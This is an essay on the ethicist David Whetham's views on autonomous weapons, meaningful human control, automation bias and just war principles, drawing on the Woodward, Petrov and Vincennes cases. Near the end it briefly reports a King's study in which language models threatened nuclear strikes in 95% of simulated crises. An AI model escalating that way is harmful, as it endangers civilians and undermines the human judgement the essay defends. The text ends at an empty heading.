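# David Whetham on autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

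## David Whetham's work and the terms of the debate

David Whetham is Professor of Ethics and the Military Profession at King's College London, where he teaches military officers and studies the ethics of war. Part of his work concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Some are already in service, mostly for shooting down missiles and aircraft, and government experts have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss what rules should apply to them. Whetham approaches the subject from the just war tradition, a body of moral thought about when states may go to war and how their forces may fight. He has written rather little directly on autonomous weapons, and some of it with co-authors, so it matters which text a claim comes from.

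### Career

Whetham studied philosophy at the London School of Economics, then took a master's degree and a doctorate in war studies at King's, according to his author profile on The Conversation. He told the Defence Research Network that he would not be doing this work without Michael Walzer, the American political philosopher whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he read as an undergraduate. Walzer argued from historical cases more than from first principles, an approach Whetham has praised as "deeply-considered but pragmatic". Whetham's own pieces on military AI also lean on cases, including those of a military dog and an admiral who held his fire.

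He joined the permanent staff at King's in 2003 and has taught ever since at the UK Defence Academy, home of the Joint Services Command and Staff College. According to his King's College London profile, *Professor David Whetham*, two to three thousand British and international officers take his ethics teaching each year. Many of them will go on to command forces or buy equipment for them. In 2015 he founded the King's Centre for Military Ethics because he could not meet the demand in person. The Centre offers free courses and produces a pack of playing cards with 52 questions for soldiers to debate, such as whether necessity is ever a reason to break the laws of war.

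In 2020 the Australian Defence Force appointed Whetham to help with its inquiry into alleged war crimes by its special forces in Afghanistan. He wrote a 28-page review of leadership and ethics in Australia's Special Operations Command, which the inquiry published that November as an annex to its findings, the Brereton Report. Comparing machines with soldiers requires a realistic picture of how soldiers behave, and few academic ethicists have had such a close view of how badly they can behave. However, his later evidence on AI does not mention the inquiry, so any claim that it shaped his views on weapons would be a guess.

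### The texts

These are the writings and statements that carry his views, or that people might take to do so, in order of date.

- 2013: Whetham (2013), in *Killer drones*, an article he wrote alone for the journal of the Royal United Services Institute, took up accountability, legitimacy and fairness in the use of remotely controlled aircraft. The same year he contributed a chapter on drones and targeted killing to a collection that the philosopher B.J. Strawser edited. He and Strawser also wrote a short piece together on using drones to monitor atrocities in Syria.
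- 2015: in "Drones to Protect", again as sole author, Whetham expanded the Syria piece into a case for flying unarmed surveillance drones over civilians at risk where no peacekeepers will go.
- 2019: with Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's, he wrote *AI in defence of uncertainty* (2019), for the blog Defence-in-Depth. It is a short essay on the danger of taking doubt out of military decisions.
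- From 2021: he has advised the Ministry of Defence as a member of its AI ethics panel. He helped to develop the ethical principles in its 2022 AI strategy, according to King's College London's *King's academic advises government on the ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and called them "a good foundation from which to build". This is institutional work, and the principles are the ministry's. The same goes for the online teaching tool on responsible AI that his team built with Dstl, the ministry's science laboratory.
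- September 2025: he gave evidence to an informal group of MPs and peers, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, which printed it in APPG AI's *AI in Military and Defence* (2025). He spoke "in a personal capacity".

People fly the kind of drone Whetham discussed in 2013 and decide whether it fires, so his arguments about drones do not automatically apply to weapons that choose their own targets. The 2025 document contains his opening statement and his answers to questions, along with a summary and a list of recommendations that the group's secretariat wrote. A call for the government to adopt "a meaningful human control doctrine" appears only in the secretariat's list. BCS, the professional body for computing, credited Whetham in its account of the session with research comparing autonomous weapons with British soldiers, but the printed evidence contains no such research.

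That leaves two texts in which Whetham discusses autonomy in weapons at any length under his own name: the 2019 essay he wrote with Payne, and the 2025 evidence, which is his alone.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition at the head of this section is close to the American one. Since 2012 the US government has called a weapon autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, adopted a similar definition in 2021. Both definitions are functional, meaning they depend on what the machine does without a person rather than on how intelligent it is, so a fairly simple device can qualify. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives into the source and explodes.

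A ship's missile defence shows how people can fit into such a system. Suppose the radar detects an anti-ship missile 20 kilometres away, closing at 700 metres a second, which gives the crew a little under half a minute. The ship's computer tracks the missile, classifies it as hostile and calculates an intercept. If a person is in the loop, the system does not fire until an operator approves the shot. If the person is on the loop, the system fires unless the operator stops it in time. The same hardware can run either way. Under the functional definition, the ship's defence is an autonomous weapon only when the operator is on the loop, because only then can it fire without further human action.

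Whetham and Payne observed in 2019 that many defensive systems would be too slow to work if a person had to monitor them and step in. Half a minute is perhaps enough time for an operator to deal with one missile, but if six arrived together, the operator would have a veto and no time to use it. Defence is also the use of autonomy that troubles people least. One witness told a UK parliamentary committee that a ship's self-defence was an easy case for allowing autonomy, provided that some relevant human control remained in the system.

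For years the British Ministry of Defence defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly than the United States did. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Christian Enemark's written evidence to a House of Lords committee, quotes the ministry's definition of an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry called a machine that follows programmed rules "automated", however little a person was involved in firing it. No existing weapon understands intent, so the ministry could correctly say, by its own definition, that it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons, although the RAF's Brimstone missile, in one of its modes, meets the American definition.

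That position has since loosened, though unevenly. In 2018 a Lords committee on AI called the definition "out of step" with those of other countries, and *Shifting definitions* (2018), by the campaign group Article 36, noted the first signs of movement that summer. A ministry policy paper of June 2022 promised "context appropriate human involvement" in weapons that "identify, select and attack targets" (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). That wording is effectively the functional definition, although it is not labelled as one. In 2023 Britain went further, backing a joint paper with the United States and others that openly used a functional definition (Article 36, 2023).

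The government still would not adopt a definition at home. A second Lords committee asked for an operational one in December 2023 (UK Parliament, *Aspiration vs reality*), and the government refused two months later, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024). One official worry was that a definition tied to particular technology would soon be out of date. Georgia Hinds, speaking for the ICRC in evidence published by UK Parliament, agreed. But a functional definition is not tied to any technology, and the ICRC's covers existing air defence systems.

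The current British wording appears in an undated ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The minister first says that the UK "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems" and does not intend to develop them. The next passage begins "When deploying autonomous weapon systems", and in it the minister promises "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" from development to deployment. Ministers thus no longer deny that British forces might use autonomous weapons, but only that they might use "fully" autonomous ones. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, complained in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) that the lack of a definition makes this denial possible.

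Whetham made a related but different complaint to the APPG AI in September 2025. He said he had heard some ministry lawyers, "in some settings", treat a system as autonomous only if it can set its own tasks in an unbounded environment with no human input. He thought this stifled policy-making and, in answer to a question, called it "disingenuous". His evidence is what he has seen himself. The published record since 2022 looks more like a refusal to define the term than a narrow definition, though either lets a minister deny that Britain is involved with killer robots.

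In December 2025, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons provisionally agreed to describe them by function, as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). The group attached the usual diplomatic condition that no part of the text is final until the whole text is agreed. For its last scheduled session, which began on 31 August 2026, the ICRC (2026) proposed additions, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

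### Discrimination and proportionality

Arguments about how these weapons would behave rely mainly on two just war principles, both of which are also part of international humanitarian law. Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military gain.

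Suppose a camera shows a man with a rifle standing by a village well. Software may easily recognise the rifle, but discrimination depends on whether the man is an insurgent, a policeman or a farmer guarding his animals. If he is an insurgent and five villagers are drawing water within the blast radius, an attack may satisfy discrimination because its target is legitimate, but someone must still judge whether the villagers' likely deaths would be excessive. They surely would be if he is a sentry dozing on a quiet afternoon, but the answer is much less clear if he is about to detonate a bomb under a crowded barracks.

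Enemark uses the example of the rifle to argue that sensors can detect the shape of a weapon but can't judge who is carrying it or why. Enemark also argues that proportionality is difficult to assess because a human life and a military objective have no common unit of measurement.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British non-profit organisation, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and has promoted it since 2013. The phrase broadly means that people must keep enough knowledge, time and authority over each attack to be responsible for it. The fullest early account is *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper that Article 36 prepared for the Geneva talks of April 2016.

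The reasoning starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. It follows that having a person in the loop is not enough. An operator on the ship who approved every shot without looking at the track would be in the loop but have very little control.

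The phrase "individual attacks" comes from the law. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the people who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target, choose the means with care and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Article 36 argued that human beings must carry out these duties for each attack, and that no programmer can discharge them in advance. It feared that the definition of a single attack would become too broad. If a commander could send a machine to search for targets across a province for a week and count that as one attack, a single legal judgment would have to cover every strike.

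The paper lists four elements of control:

1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that its users can understand how it works.
2. The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the weapon itself and the place where it will operate, including whether civilians are there.
3. A person exercises judgment and acts in good time, with the possibility of stepping in later.
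4. Some framework of accountability covers the commander and also those who build the weapon, maintain it and supply the information.

The second element depends heavily on area and time. In equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates on its own over a wider area or for longer is less predictable, and people have less control over it. The ship's defence is relatively easy to predict and control because it engages an incoming missile within seconds, usually over open water. A Harpy may circle for hours, and people may walk up to the radar site after the launch.

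Under the functional definition, a weapon can therefore be autonomous and still be under meaningful human control. In 2016 Article 36 instead suggested that states define lethal autonomous weapons as those that operate without the necessary control, which would make every such weapon objectionable by definition.

The paper does not specify how much of each element is sufficient. Article 36 used "meaningful" to mark a threshold that states had yet to negotiate, and accepted that "appropriate", "effective" or "necessary" would leave the same question open. It preferred "meaningful" partly because "appropriate" ties the standard to context. British ministers have since promised involvement that is "meaningful and context-appropriate". In 2025, Whetham spoke of "meaningful or appropriate human control" without choosing between the two terms.

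## Why human doubt matters in decisions to fire

In a 2019 essay on Defence-in-Depth, Whetham and Payne defend doubt as a safeguard in war. They first discuss machines that fire on their own, then machines that only advise people, and raise a different worry about each.

### The argument of the essay

British policy in 2019 was to keep a person in or on the loop for every life-or-death decision. Whetham and Payne expected autonomous weapons to arrive anyway, starting with defences that cannot wait for a person to decide. Nobody has a firm definition of a defensive weapon, and no state wants to fall behind its rivals, so they thought autonomy was "most unlikely to stop there". The forecast is plausible, but the step from defensive weapons to other kinds is its weakest, because a government can tell a gun that shoots down missiles from a drone that hunts people, and could allow the gun and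 ban the drone.

Whetham and Payne argue that a commander can satisfy every legal test for firing and still be about to kill a planeload of civilians. Rules of engagement set out when forces may fire, but not whether they should. Requiring autonomous weapons to apply a list of legal tests before they fire may therefore not restrain them enough.

They then concede that machines have several advantages. A machine does not get angry or tired, and they call tiredness the largest single factor in bad ethical decisions. If machines shared a network, all of them could learn from one mistake almost at once. In most situations a human expert does worse than a person or machine following a few simple rules. So if the aim were to raise the average standard of decisions, machines might well be the better choice.

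But Whetham and Payne think a few extreme cases "make the difference", rather than the average. In those cases, someone has to keep asking questions after every criterion on the list has been met. They could not see how to build a machine that would do this. They also could not see how to give it a consistent ethics, because people fudge the conflict between doing the greatest good and the duty to care for everyone equally, and may change their minds halfway through.

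The rest of the essay is about people who take a machine's advice. Whetham and Payne expect officers to treat a computer's answer as definitive, as drivers do when they follow their satnavs into rivers. They call this "machine-bias", though the usual name is automation bias. They worry less about a wrong answer than about the temptation to act on any answer with certainty when caution would be wiser, above all in a crisis that could turn nuclear. For examples of useful caution, they refer readers to the chapter on patience in *Military Virtues*, a collection that Whetham edited with Michael Skerker and Don Carrick.

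Whetham and Payne conclude only that military readers should be wary of losing uncertainty. They do not call for a ban, nor do they call for a person in every loop, since they have just argued that some defences leave no time for one. In those systems, any human doubt has to come earlier, when someone decides whether to switch the weapon on.

### Woodward and the Brazilian airliner

Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward led the British task force that sailed to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina in 1982. An aircraft approached the fleet on an intercept course with an apparently hostile profile. The law and his rules of engagement both allowed Woodward to shoot, but he held his fire. The aircraft was a Brazilian airliner flying from Durban to Rio de Janeiro.

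He had good reason to suspect it. On 21 April the Argentine air force had sent a Boeing 707, an airliner used as a transport, to look for the fleet. The 707 carried only a civilian weather radar, but its crew saw the British carriers through a gap in the clouds, according to Força Aérea's *Malvinas/Falklands* (2022). A Sea Harrier fighter came up to meet it, and the two crews photographed each other. The rules of engagement allowed the British pilot only to escort an intruder away. The next day the rules changed to permit the use of weapons. A big jet heading for the ships now looked like a spy plane, and the British were free to shoot it down.

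*Sir John 'Sandy' Woodward* (Keleny, 2013), an obituary that draws on his memoir, reports that Woodward prevented the shooting with 20 seconds to spare. Neither the obituary nor the 2019 essay explains why he stopped, and the case for human judgment depends heavily on his reason. Airliners fly known routes at steady heights. If someone on the flagship compared the aircraft's track with the airline routes, a computer could make the same comparison in far less than 20 seconds. If Woodward instead felt an unease that he could not have put into words, it is much harder to see how a programmer could have reproduced it in software.

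The episode supports what Whetham and Payne say about checklists, since Woodward had every permission he needed and firing would have been a disaster, but it is weaker evidence about machines. In the same war, a mistaken identification did lead to deaths. On 6 June, at night, the crew of the destroyer HMS Cardiff mistook a British Army helicopter for an Argentine transport plane and shot it down, killing all four men aboard.

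### Petrov and the five missiles

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight a siren went off and the word "LAUNCH" lit up in red. The computer, which analysed satellite data, rated the warning as highly reliable. It then showed four more American missiles. Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL.

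Whetham and Payne write that Petrov did not report the data because he refused to believe it, and that a report would probably have led to a Soviet launch. Both points need correcting. Petrov did ring his commanders, and told them it was a false alarm, according to Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told Korducki that alerts went up the chain automatically anyway. Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop one. The leadership needed several confirmations, and would have decided to fire only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig said, although he thought Petrov had shown courage.

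Petrov's reasons are better documented than Woodward's. His main reason was that the United States would open a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts. His training had led him to expect hundreds. He also distrusted the satellites. The ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. In a 2004 interview that The Register (2013) quotes, he said that he and his team had followed an operating procedure he had written himself and had checked all the systems.

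So not every relevant criterion had been met. Petrov had more criteria than the computer did, and a programmer could have added most of them. For example, suppose that a real attack comes on one night in a million, that the satellites always detect it, and that they give a false alarm on one night in a thousand. Then only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, while false alarms nearly always show that few, the chance that a five-missile alarm is real falls to about one in 100,000. Software can do this calculation instantly, and Whetham and Payne mention that machines already use this kind of reasoning, called Bayesian. The warning system evidently gave no weight to the number of missiles, since it rated even a single launch as reliable.

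The defensible claim is narrower than the essay's. A programmer can add any particular check once somebody has thought of it, so a person's advantage lies in situations nobody anticipated. Petrov's case does not clearly show that advantage, and Woodward's may not either. The technology has also advanced since 2019. Given a radar track, a present-day language model can suggest innocent explanations that no programmer listed in advance. Only trials can show whether it would do so reliably in 20 seconds with bad data.

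### The Vincennes

Whetham and Payne chose two cases in which a doubter was right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

The ship carried Aegis, an advanced network of radars and computers for air defence, and many people at first suspected that Aegis had failed. The navy's inquiry found that it had worked. Operators in combat for the first time had misread their screens, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that they passed the errors to Captain Will Rogers, who ordered two missiles fired. In the first official account, the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside the civilian air corridor. The inquiry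 found that it was climbing, was flying at less than 475 miles an hour and had stayed inside the corridor, according to Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

The transponder on Iran Air Flight 655, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar, was sending a civilian code throughout, but members of the Vincennes crew reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. The crew of USS Sides, another American warship nearby, judged the same aircraft not to be hostile and turned to other things seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

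The computers may have been partly at fault. *The Vicennes incident* explores the possibility that the track numbers for Flight 655 and another aircraft became switched, so that anyone who asked for the altitude under the wrong number would have got the other aircraft's. Even so, this was not automation bias as Whetham and Payne describe it, because the crew believed they were under attack despite correct data on their own ship. They were expecting an attack, not trusting a wrong answer from a machine. A fairly simple program that compared their reports with the recorded altitude could have given them reason to doubt. This supports using machines to check crews' reports, but it does not show that Aegis would have held its fire if left to decide alone.

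Doubt about whether to fire can also lead to deaths. In May 1987, in the Persian Gulf, the crew of the frigate USS Stark did not fire on an approaching Iraqi jet, and the jet's missiles killed 37 of the crew. Measuring the value of doubt would require counting the attacks that hesitation let through as well as the airliners it saved. Nobody seems to have done this, and Whetham and Payne do not try.

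Sometimes a careful commander has no reason to doubt. Ray Ramos, who once led a US Army Ranger platoon, describes such a case in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position. He authorised fire, and his men engaged the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos says that software able to flag contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision in close combat on the ground. He is more comfortable with autonomous weapons at high altitude and over open ocean, where there is less to confuse a sensor. This view is awkward for the 2019 essay, because Woodward's airliner was flying high over open ocean.

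### Average error and extreme error

A numerical example can illustrate Whetham and Payne's claim that extreme cases matter more than the average. Suppose a navy has to judge 10,000 unidentified aircraft, and an ordinary error of any kind kills two people. The figures in this example are invented, except for the number of people on the airliner, which is taken from Flight 655.

| | Ordinary errors | Deaths from them | Airliners shot down | Deaths from them | Total deaths |
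|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | 100 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Machine | 19 | 38 | 1 | 290 | 328 |

The machine makes a fifth as many errors as the human but kills 128 more people, so an average error rate would be a poor guide to which of them to trust.

However, this result depends on the zero in the crews' row, and we can't assume a zero when the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner. If the crews in the example also shot down one airliner, their total would be 490 and the machine would be safer. Let *m* be the number of airliners the machine shoots down per 10,000 aircraft, and *h* the number human crews shoot down. The machine does more harm only if 38 + 290*m* is greater than 200 + 290*h*, which means *m* − *h* must exceed about 0.56, or roughly one extra airliner for every 18,000 aircraft assessed. A navy could look for a failure rate of that size in simulation.

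The argument for keeping human doubt is much stronger for nuclear warning, as in Petrov's bunker, than on Woodward's flagship. If the rare failure killed 100 million people, one extra war in about six billion decisions would cancel out the machine's advantage. No trial could measure a rate that small, so a good average record would be almost no evidence that the machine was safe.

Machines with the same software will all make the same mistake, perhaps on the same day, until someone finds it. Whetham and Payne count it as an advantage that linked machines can then all learn from that mistake. Human crews differ more in their judgments, as the crews of the Sides and the Vincennes did over Flight 655.

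### Machines that are unsure

Perhaps engineers could build the doubt in. Whetham and Payne mention a proposal by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, to design machines to be uncertain about what people want. Russell is concerned about what he calls the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that this included his food. A machine that is certain of its goal has no reason to check with a person before it acts, but one that treats its instructions as an incomplete guide to what people want does, because the answer may stop it from doing something they would hate. It should check whenever the harm it might avoid outweighs what would be lost by waiting.

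Whetham and Payne say that this might avoid unintended consequences, or might just produce "indecisive ditherers". They add that overconfident people could build machines that copy their overconfidence. They don't take the point further, but the risk of dithering clearly depends on how much time there is. Petrov could wait some minutes for the ground radar, and Woodward had 20 seconds to spare, but a ship's defence against a fast missile may have less than half a minute in total. Someone has to decide in advance how much weight the machine should give to delay. If they give it too much, the machine will never ask, and if they give it too little, the machine may still be asking when the missile hits.

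The essay also does not address a difference between Russell's proposal and the cases of Woodward and Petrov. Russell's machine is designed to be uncertain about what people want. Woodward knew what his government wanted and Petrov knew his orders, but both were unsure what was in the sky. A machine designed to be uncertain about its instructions might still treat its radar data as certain, so Russell's proposal would not by itself reproduce what either man did.

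### Testing automation bias

Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra tested how people respond to a machine's advice when deciding whether to shoot. The Australian Army published the results in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Vision AI is software that finds and labels objects in video. Whetham was not an author, but Defence-in-Depth lists co-author Deane-Peter Baker as a visiting fellow at the centre Whetham directs.

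Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues distinguish two errors that automation bias can cause. A person may act on a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it, or may fail to act because the machine gave no warning. They suggest that people over-rely on machines partly from mental laziness and partly from the comfort of sharing the blame.

Their subjects were officer cadets, 54 in August 2024 and 27 others that September. Each played a gunner with a remotely controlled weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger produced either a weapon or something harmless. In one set of clips, the stranger wore military or civilian clothes and produced a rifle or a camera. In the other, the stranger was a man or a woman and produced a gun or a phone. The researchers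 labelled some clips correctly and some wrongly, and left the rest unlabelled. After the August group ignored the labels, the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for the September group, in case the originals had been too easy.

The labels made no statistically significant difference in either round. With clear pictures, the cadets decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with wrong ones. With blurred pictures they did best with wrong labels, at 72.2%, against 69.4% with correct labels and 66.7% with none. (The researchers give these as results for the rifle and camera clips, but they average out to the totals for all the clips.)

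The object the stranger held mattered far more. In the researchers' statistical model, a cadet facing someone in uniform with a rifle and a wrong label made the correct choice 94% of the time in the clear clips. When the person held a camera instead, that fell to 32%, so about two in three cadets would have fired. In the blurred clips, four in five would have fired. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape.

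They also conclude that the cadets hesitated to shoot, because the success rate in the clear clips was 96.1% for holding fire and only 68.9% for shooting. That is hard to reconcile with how many people holding cameras the cadets shot. The figures fit together much better if they show how often each choice, to hold fire or to shoot, was correct. On that reading, cadets who held fire were nearly always right, while about three shots in ten hit someone harmless. They would then have fired in roughly seven clips out of ten, although only half showed a weapon. They were also very confident, even when wrong, and more so with the blurred pictures. In this they seem more like the crew of the Vincennes than a driver obeying a satnav.

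The experiments therefore do not support the worry about automation bias, but they were not a hard test of it. Many cadets stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed, and the labels contained many mistakes. The cadets were not tired, and some found the clips too slow to feel urgent. The blurred round was also small. In the rifle and camera clips, the model estimated accuracy at 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and even this 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

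Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use labels that are right 80% of the time. Even 80% may be too low to test how people behave once they have learned to expect the machine to be right, which is what Whetham and Payne fear.

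## Whether machines could meet just war principles better than soldiers

Whetham has previously made an ethical case for another new kind of weapon, drones flown by people. In a 2015 blog article, *Remote Killing and Victory in War*, he argued that much of the bad press about drones comes from one use, targeted killing. He saw several advantages in ordinary military operations. The aircrew are safe. A Reaper, the large armed drone that the RAF flew in Afghanistan, can deliver a weapon more accurately than almost any other platform, so a smaller warhead does the same job and kills fewer bystanders. Because nobody is shooting at them, pilots also have time to think, which arguably leads to better decisions.

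His reservation was about how wars start and end. A government that expects few civilian deaths and none among its own troops may use force before it is a last resort. The enemy may also conclude that a state willing to kill but not to risk its own people does not care much about its cause. The enemy could then wait out the attacks or strike at civilians in the state's own cities. Wars might become more frequent and harder to settle. Whetham confined this worry to operations that rely heavily or entirely on drones. Replying to a reader, he placed drones on a spectrum of stand-off weapons that begins with the thrown rock, and said that the real difference lies in how people use them.

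### Taking away the pilot

The argument from accuracy only partly applies to a weapon with no operator. Good guidance would still make a missile land where it was aimed, and a small warhead would still limit the damage around that point. But the Reaper's crew also decide what to aim at, and a weapon that was poor at recognizing targets would hit the wrong person however good its guidance.

In the drone article, calm is valuable because it gives a person room to deliberate, so the argument depends on having a pilot. A machine feels no fear, and Whetham and Payne later counted freedom from anger and tiredness in its favour, but armed forces most want autonomy where there is no time to deliberate or no radio link. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that soldiers' virtues still matter in low-risk warfare, and point to the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine. If they are right, a good remote pilot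 contributes more than calm.

The worry about starting wars applies at least as strongly to autonomous weapons. Piloted drones already spare their crews from danger, so autonomy changes little there. But autonomous aircraft don't each need a pilot, so a government could launch far more of them. The worry about weak resolve is less convincing. Ukraine uses drones on an enormous scale, and few people doubt that it means to fight, because its people are plainly at risk in other ways.

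### The study that BCS reported

Ten years later Whetham told the APPG AI that he was "cautiously optimistic" and would not give the warnings about autonomous weapons that people might expect from an ethicist. He thought AI offered chances to act more ethically "while enhancing rather than compromising military effectiveness". His example was a research project on drones that evacuate casualties, with AI helping to decide who needs treatment first.

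BCS, which had people in the room, reported that Whetham's research had found that lethal autonomous weapons adhered more closely to British Army values than British soldiers did, with no loss of military effectiveness.

The research is missing from Whetham's printed evidence. The only study he cites there found that officers on the Advanced Command and Staff Course lacked basic knowledge of AI. According to the printed document, some points were left out, so he may have described the weapons research in a passage the editors cut. The secretariat recommends that researchers "continue" to validate the ethical performance of AI against human judgement, which suggests that someone mentioned such work. But the BCS phrase about effectiveness is close to what Whetham said just before he brought up casualty evacuation, and its writer may have combined two separate points.

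No published paper on the research seems to exist. Without one, nobody outside the project can tell whether the "weapons" were real systems, simulated ones or a language model answering written questions. The scenarios, the number and experience of the soldiers, the scoring and the size of the difference are also unknown. The value of the comparison depends a good deal on whether the soldiers faced the same scenarios as the machines or the researchers took the soldiers' conduct from records of real operations, where people were tired and under fire. It also depends on how the researchers measured effectiveness, since a weapon that seldom fires could easily comply with just war principles.

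The Australian Army Research Centre published enough detail about its experiments with officer cadets for readers to question the researchers' interpretation of the results. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), few benchmarks systematically assess how AI models behave in military decisions, so comparable work on machines is scarce.

The result can also depend on the scenario chosen. Kenneth Payne, Whetham's co-author in 2019, put three leading language models through simulated nuclear crises, and they threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of them, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). That figure counts threats, not launches, and a nuclear crisis has little in common with a patrol. Still, a reader who knew only Payne's result would expect machines to be reckless, while the BCS account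 alone would suggest that they behave better than soldiers.

### From values to targets

The British Army has six values: courage, discipline, respect for others, integrity, loyalty and selfless commitment. *Ethics Foundations*, a card in the teaching tool that Whetham's team built, explains why armed forces have such values. They hope that encouraging certain behaviour and promoting those who show it will put people in place who decide well in the most extreme situations.

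The values are therefore a way to shape and select people, and some of them hardly apply to a machine. A weapon that cannot be afraid does not need courage, and one with no interests of its own has nothing to give up for the team. It might get full marks for both by default. If the researchers added up scores for all six values, the machine could score higher than the soldiers without being any safer for civilians.

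Respect for others comes closest to the principle of discrimination. But a written scenario usually identifies everyone for the machine, while a weapon in the field has to work out who people are from a camera. Suppose a weapon that never knowingly attacks a civilian searches a town of 1,000 adults, 20 of them fighters. If its software recognises 95% of the fighters and mistakes 5% of the civilians for fighters, it will attack 19 fighters and 49 civilians. Civilians would make up 72% of its targets, even though it might have done perfectly in a test of values. A soldier with the same error rates would do just as badly. To find out whether machines or soldiers are better, researchers would have to compare their error rates in realistic conditions, with dust, disguises and frightened people behaving oddly.

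### Putting numbers on proportionality

Proportionality is even harder to test. A computer may well be better than a soldier at predicting the effects of a blast, but the military gain depends on the wider plan. A bridge that is vital on the eve of an enemy retreat may be worthless two days later. Enemark raises the further problem that military gain and civilian harm have no common unit.

Some engineers would let the machine decide how to weigh lives against military gains. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes an approach in which an autonomous system could run many simulated scenarios with different levels of proportionality and of protection for its own side. The system would derive a weight for each of these two factors, then decide whether to fire.

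Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, wants commanders to set the weights. In 2014 he chaired a commission on drones which concluded that no one could programme autonomous weapons to follow the Geneva Conventions in ground operations, for example by distinguishing civilians from combatants or judging proportionality. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, a 2026 essay published by Engelsberg Ideas, he writes that recent advances in AI have changed his mind.

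Omand notes that an officer already asks certain questions before firing, such as whether the target is legitimate, how good the intelligence is, how many civilians are likely to die, and whether there is another way or time to wait. He regards the answers as trade-offs between competing values, which a trained system could make using weights that commanders had assigned. The system would log the weights, so an investigator could see afterwards how it had reached its decision, and the commander who set them would be accountable. An investigator has much less evidence of how a soldier reached a decision in three seconds under fire. Omand expects such systems to make fewer errors overall and to be easier to introduce at sea than in a crowded city. He does not claim that the machine would be a moral agent.

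The essay contains no test results, and its conclusion is only that training an AI to act ethically "should be possible". That limited conclusion is reasonable. AI models now interpret scenes far better than anything the commission could have examined in 2014, so the commission's flat denial is no longer reliable. But logging the weights would expose only mistakes in the weights themselves. If the camera at the village well detects one villager because a wall hides the other four, the log will contain a weight that everybody approves of but the wrong number of people. And if the machine derives its own weights, as the engineers propose, there will be no accountable commander of the kind Omand describes.

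### Machines as moral agents

Enemark would object even if the numbers were right. Enemark argues in evidence to the Lords committee that discrimination and proportionality require moral judgement, that only a moral agent can exercise it, and that AI merely computes. Following rules cannot replace that judgement, because sometimes keeping a rule and breaking it both lead to a bad outcome, and sometimes the rule itself is wrong. Soldiers have also spared enemies whom the law allowed them to kill, and a force that hands the decision to machines loses the chance for such mercy. Enemark therefore recommends that the government reserve moral decisions for humans.

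Part of this argument depends on what AI can do, and that part is dated. Enemark assumed narrow systems that match shapes and called human-level AI highly speculative, but a current language model can at least discuss why a farmer might be carrying a rifle. The claim about agency isn't dated in the same way, because no amount of good performance could refute it. For the same reason, it has little bearing on how many people would die. Whether the missile comes matters much more to the villagers at the well than whether a moral agent held it back. A commander could even partly replace mercy with a rule that the weapon never attack anyone asleep, which would save the sleeping sentry even though no one had looked at him and decided to spare him.

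### The risk to civilians

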